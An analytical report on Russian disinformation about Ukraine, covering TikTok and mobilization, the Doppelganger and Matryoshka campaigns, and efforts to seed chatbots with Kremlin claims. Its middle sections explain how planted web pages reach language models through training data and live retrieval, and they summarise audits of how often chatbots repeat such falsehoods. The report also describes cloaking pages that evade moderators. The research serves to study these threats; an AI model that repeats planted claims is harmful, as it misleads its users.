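There is a reasonable case that TikTok videos hurt mobilization. TikTok had 21.5 million users in Ukraine at the start of 2026, including 12.6 million men, and 27% of Ukrainians surveyed by the Ukrainian organization Opora in mid-2024 said they got news there. A video can slow mobilization by making a man put off reporting for another month, even if it doesn't convince him that the front has collapsed. Ukrainska Pravda also argues that Russia first pays to get a topic trending, and that Ukrainians then make their own videos about it to attract views. If so, a count of fake accounts misses most of the effect.

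A TikTok video can bring trouble to a particular address. *Мережа на 21 мільйон підписників* (Величко, 2026) describes one from 2 November 2026 in which a woman in a medic's uniform kneels before police outside a house near Kyiv and shouts at them to open the doors. The story that 40 people were being held and tortured in the basement, and that one had died, went viral. Police denied that anyone had died or was there illegally. The woman was a real person filming herself, so the video didn't need AI. Величко places her in a "network" of bloggers, politicians and activists with 21 million followers, but specifies that the word does not imply a single command or proven coordination.

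Calls to action can also fail. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) reports that at least 25 TikTok accounts used AI-made clips to call people to protests on 25 March 2026, but the protests never took place. Biro's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* had already described AI videos in Moldova from the Russian campaign known as Matryoshka.

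The case for real grievances rests largely on Detector Media's study of videos that TikTok showed under the hashtag for "mobilization" on 16–20 March 2026. The researchers used the web version without logging in and coded 503 videos about mobilization in Ukraine. They did not study what users thought of the videos.

| What the video contained | Videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Force during mobilization, shown or mentioned | 191 | 38% |
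| Criticism of mobilization | 129 | 26% |
| Approval of evading service | 40 | 8% |
| Arguments for serving | 40 | 8% |

Of the 129 critical videos, 68 rejected mobilization itself, and the rest objected to how officials carried it out. AI-made manipulation was present but not dominant. A video with 7.6 million views showed a real search in a corruption case, in which investigators found nearly $6 million in cash. Senior officials hardly appeared. In April 2026 Fedorov, then defense minister, listed 30 tasks in a report on his first three months without using the word "mobilization".

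The bot network Texty studied also drew relatively few views, about 4 million in a few weeks of summer 2024, compared with 470 million in June alone for videos tagged with the enlistment offices on Ukrainian TikTok. Even Kovalenko did not always allege fabrication. In March 2025 he said that Russia was helping to push videos of "busification", slang for recruiters forcing men into minibuses, to Western and especially American audiences (UNN's *Russian propaganda has intensified on X and TikTok*). Russia can do that with genuine footage. Топольник and Борищук (2026) found in *«Черга доходить до жінок»* that in August 2026 propagandists likewise exploited a public argument about drafting childless women, which had begun with a petition that drew fewer than 600 signatures in a week.

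But the grievances in Detector Media's sample are not purely spontaneous. The account that began with six neutral videos appeared 80 times in the five days. If those were 80 different clips, one account supplied about a sixth of the sample and perhaps 40% of the videos about force. The incidents may still be real, even when someone is working hard to make them seem constant.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare regions that saw many of the fake videos with regions that saw few, before and after TikTok removed a network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of summoned men who report rises from 60% to 63% in the first group and from 65% to 66% in the second. The removal would then account for about two percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If reporting fell after each corruption scandal and barely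 moved after removals, grievances would be the better explanation.

The army would have to supply the reporting figures, which it has good reason to keep secret, and TikTok would have to supply view counts by region. TikTok doesn't give Ukrainian researchers access to that data, and it removed view counts from the public dashboard that Texty had used. A survey experiment would be easier, though it would measure what men say they would do rather than what they do. One group would watch a video of a fake soldier, another would watch the real search footage, a third would watch both, and a fourth would watch neither. The group that watched both matters most, because a fake soldier's complaint about his commanders may persuade only people who have already seen officials caught with cash.

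## What did he say about fake news sites, Doppelganger, Matryoshka and chatbots?

Around May 2025, Kovalenko said that Russia was mass-producing fake news sites and pseudo-analysis and tuning them for search engines so that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would repeat Kremlin messages, according to UNN's *Russia is "poisoning" AI language models with fakes about Ukraine*. Leaked plans from a Kremlin contractor support his claim that Russia is trying to do this. Chatbots do sometimes repeat the planted claims, but in tests the rate ranged from 5% to about a third, and nobody appears to have shown that this has reduced Western support for Ukraine. He did not name Doppelganger or Matryoshka, the two best-known Russian campaigns that imitate Western media, in that statement, and his public comments on either are hard to find. The account below of how they work comes from other people.

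Kovalenko's examples of the messages were "Nazi Ukraine", "American biological weapons" and a Donbas occupied by Ukraine. He called the method a new level of disinformation because it works through the models instead of trolls. He was describing Russia's goal and gave no figure for how often it succeeds. He also said that Russia uses AI to analyze millions of posts, find where a society is anxious or tired, and aim fakes there.

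Odessa Journal's *How AI is shaping modern warfare and information battles* adds that the Center had recorded 191 Russian operations involving AI since early 2025. Like the Center's count of "information threats", the figure comes without a definition. In October 2026, after Kovalenko had left office, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces gave a similar warning about millions of fake articles, according to *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026).

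### Two routes into a chatbot

One route is through training data. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, filter it and train a model on it. A claim that appears often enough in that text can shape what the model writes, and the answer will cite no source for it. This route is slow because planted text has no effect until the next round of training, but the effect can outlast the websites.

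DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how the network's content could reach chatbots through Wikipedia. Wikipedia contributors had cited sites in the network, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. The network has about 150 sites, and about 40 of them are in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. It only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

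The other route is live retrieval. A chatbot with web access searches for the user's question, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. A planted page can affect answers from the time a search engine indexes it until the page disappears or the chatbot company blocks the site. Kovalenko's remark about search engines fits this route better, since a high search ranking matters much less for training.

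A researcher could separate the two by asking the same model the same question with web search on and off. If the false claim appears only with search on, retrieval is the cause.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. The ten included the three Kovalenko named, according to the copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database.

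A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. The researchers entered prompts from Manchester and Bern and repeated each one several times, because chatbots' answers vary. NewsGuard's more recent *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false claims in the news generally, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard.

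| Test | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | On 15 false claims from the Pravda network | About 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | On 10 false claims in the news | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 30 questions on 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About 25% failed to debunk the claim |

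Alyukov and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two rates to faults in NewsGuard's method. They say the company did not publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

Their data suggest that the wording of the prompts is only part of the reason. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, and those five account for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers came from those prompts, the share of false answers to them would be 13%, well short of a third. The rest of the gap probably comes from how they coded the answers, which NewsGuard prompts they picked, and which chatbots each study tested. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller products such as Inflection's Pi, which did worst in NewsGuard's next yearly audit.

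Scores for individual chatbots are even less stable. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. Four months later, in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit of claims in the news, Gemini had one of the lowest rates of bad answers. According to The Decoder, its rate was 17%, compared with 10% for Claude and 40% for ChatGPT. The published rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered about 30 questions, and Claude's 10% would be three bad answers.

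The overall rate in that audit was double the rate of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes in that time: companies made chatbots decline fewer questions and gave them access to the web. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so some of the rise reflects more answers. The rest is consistent with chatbots retrieving falsehoods from the web.

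NPR asked the chatbots two questions about each claim, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that took the claim for granted ("why did this happen?"). For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot corrected the premise. An answer counted as a debunking only if it was right from the start, analyzed the claim soundly and reached the correct conclusion. The failures therefore include muddled answers as well as false ones.

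When NPR counted only answers that did not challenge the claim at all, the chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries that search engines put above their results failed more often, and those on Microsoft's Bing usually failed to debunk the claims. NPR does not give a separate rate for Russian claims. All the chatbots it tested had web access, so the results can't show how the false claims reached them.

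NPR and Alyukov and colleagues both asked their questions in English, which may be the language chatbots handle best. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that AI companies may not have enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of the training data. That would matter in Czechia and Slovakia, where the Center had warned of pro-Russian material.

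### Poisoning or gaps in coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that most such answers come from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were to narrow questions, such as those about detailed stories of biological laboratories in Armenia. None of the 96 answers to questions about broad, widely debunked claims cited one. The researchers reason that if the network had poisoned the chatbots, they would cite its sites in response to all kinds of questions.

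The two explanations overlap, though, because a void explains why a planted page gets read, but somebody still has to plant it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting such voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that translates everything will fill some voids by accident.

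The study weakens Kovalenko's examples. "Nazi Ukraine" and "American biological weapons" are old, general claims that reliable sources have rebutted many times, so a chatbot has many accurate sources to draw on. A new, oddly specific story is a bigger risk, at least until someone checks it.

### The contractor's plans

Most of the evidence that Russia is trying to influence chatbots comes from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reviewed 73 leaked files dated from May 2023 to April 2026. A plan for Germany reported that 200,000 web pages had already been created and set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and "training" six AI platforms. Another plan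 proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia that would accuse a leading politician of fabricated crimes.

Few of the files carry the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers thought they were genuine. Bloomberg also used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed.

This is close to what Kovalenko described a year earlier, including the pseudo-analysis, which comes from a "World Center for Strategic Studies" that rewrites articles from established journals to suit the Kremlin. The monitoring that corresponds to his claim about mapping emotions is more ordinary, and similar to what any large public relations firm does. One plan was to collect posts from 10,000 opinion leaders' accounts, and the tracking sites that Bloomberg found group posts under hashtags such as #MigrantCrisis.

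The targets measure work done rather than results. Outsiders can't train ChatGPT by editing articles on their own website, so "training" a platform presumably means publishing text and hoping the chatbot picks it up. In Armenia, a hosting company suspended three Wikipedia-style sites on 9 June 2026, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of Russian fakes, won the election.

Other operators also produce fake news sites in bulk. The security firm Recorded Future found that a network called CopyCop launched over 200 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin's trolls return with AI-powered media fakes*. CopyCop writes the articles with its own copies of a model based on Meta's Llama 3, so it has no account for an AI company to notice and ban.

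### Doppelganger

The Social Design Agency and another contractor, Struktura, started Doppelganger in 2022. They copy the design of a real news site and put it at a similar address, with another ending instead of ".com". Usually only one article on the page is fake, and the other links lead to the real outlet. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, describes the method in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

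Fake accounts then post links on social media. A link rarely goes straight to the copy, because platforms would soon block the address. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the American detection firm Alethea, traces a four-stage chain in October 2026: the posted link, a cloaking page, a redirect server and the fake site. A cloaking page typically shows moderators something harmless and lets the intended readers through. If a platform blocks the posted link, the operators only have to replace that link.

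In that wave more than 50 fake personas on X each posted once. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts, without adding any text, in replies under popular posts about politics, celebrities and sport. Monitoring tools that search for keywords miss replies with no text. Alethea estimates that the accounts made at least 150,000 such posts in three days, of which about 38,000 were still visible on 10 October after X had suspended many of the accounts. The seed posts got little genuine engagement. Alethea also warns that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite the fake articles because Google has indexed them, but it reports no case of this.

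The wave had less to do with Ukraine than earlier ones. In 2024 the network posed as American conservatives who opposed aid to Ukraine, but in 2026 its posts for Americans presented the Democrats as enemies of Israel. The French posts still mentioned Ukraine and blamed cuts at home on President Macron's support for it. Ukrainians get copies of their own media too. That same month, LetsData found a bot network promoting a fake Ukrinform site.

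The public information on Doppelganger comes from outside researchers and governments. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, reported on it in 2023. In September 2024 the US Justice Department filed an affidavit to seize some of the websites. The affidavit included internal documents, and in it the department said the Social Design Agency was under the "direction and control" of the Russian government.

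### Matryoshka

Matryoshka's operators make short videos and images with the logos of real media, rather than copied websites, and post them through fake accounts. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, they then email examples of the fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organizations and ask them to check whether the material is real. These requests waste the checkers' time. Even if a real outlet labels a fake false, its coverage may show the fake to a larger audience than the bots could reach themselves.

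The volunteer group Antibot4Navalny, which tracks pro-Russian bots, has followed the campaign most persistently. In November 2026 it shared with journalists more than ten fakes about "secret prisons" in which Ukraine supposedly tortured soldiers and foreigners. The fakes imitated France 24, Euronews and other outlets, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots launch disinfo campaign claiming Ukraine runs "secret prisons"* (2026). Viginum published a study of Matryoshka in 2024. The Romanian investigative site Context.ro found over 100 TikTok accounts spreading AI videos in Moldova before the country's 2025 election.

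Fact-checking a fake gives its operators attention, but ignoring it can leave a data void. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Matryoshka uses the same technique, but NPR doesn't name the campaign behind the video. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Researchers including Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich have found that fact-checks can greatly improve chatbots' answers once the fact-checks are in the training data.

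### Output, audiences and Western support

Kovalenko's claim that AI increases output has good support. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, which was evident because some published articles included parts of the instructions to the model. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change. The researchers could not rule out that something else about the operation had changed at the same time.

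They also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. Both sets moved readers toward the article's main point, with no significant difference between them. The experiment is evidence that such an article can persuade someone who reads it, but it doesn't show how many people would have read one without being paid to.

Most of the operations with known audiences reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted a supposed research body, the International Burke Institute. Its website claimed to feature world-famous experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical social media posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000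 to 20,000 followers each. Meta had also seen little genuine sharing of Doppelganger's fake outlets on its platforms, according to an older CyberScoop report.

This evidence suggests that the campaigns don't reach many Westerners directly. It is much less relevant to chatbots, because a chatbot can pick up planted text that has no human readers or followers. The audits are a better test of that part of Kovalenko's claim.

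The contractors report much bigger numbers. Baker and Bengani found that in September 2025 the Social Design Agency claimed 86 million views for a fabricated story about Zelensky buying his mother apartments in Dubai. The company had a reason to exaggerate, because the Kremlin pays it. Rid read an earlier leak of about 3,000 of its files and concluded that the Kremlin was its most important audience. The company listed 163 press reports about its work in one spreadsheet, and boasted of the name "Doppelganger" in the first sentence of a promotional video for the presidential administration. It also took credit, without good evidence, for remarks by American politicians.

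Rid thinks the campaigns had a real effect, but mainly because Western journalists and officials wrote about them so anxiously. The same leak contained only one example of AI use, a note about making memes in the style of Monet and Gauguin, and the timing of the comments suggested that people had posted them by hand. The leak covers the period before Kovalenko's statement, so it doesn't contradict him about 2025. Lyndell's *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026) draws on newer hacked correspondence and describes strategists who use AI to find each country's most sensitive issues, but she still concludes that the team has had "more failures than successes".

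The best example of a fake that may have affected Western support is a story that Zelensky had bought yachts. DC Weekly published it in late 2023, Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it, and within weeks Senator JD Vance was asking on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. A fake can matter even with few readers if one of them votes in Congress. Lyndell attributes the story to Doppelganger partly because the agency kept the reposts in a folder for the Kremlin, but this is weak evidence of authorship because the agency claims credit so freely. Vance and Greene also opposed aid to Ukraine before the story appeared. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024 after months of delay, and nobody has shown that the yacht story prolonged the delay.
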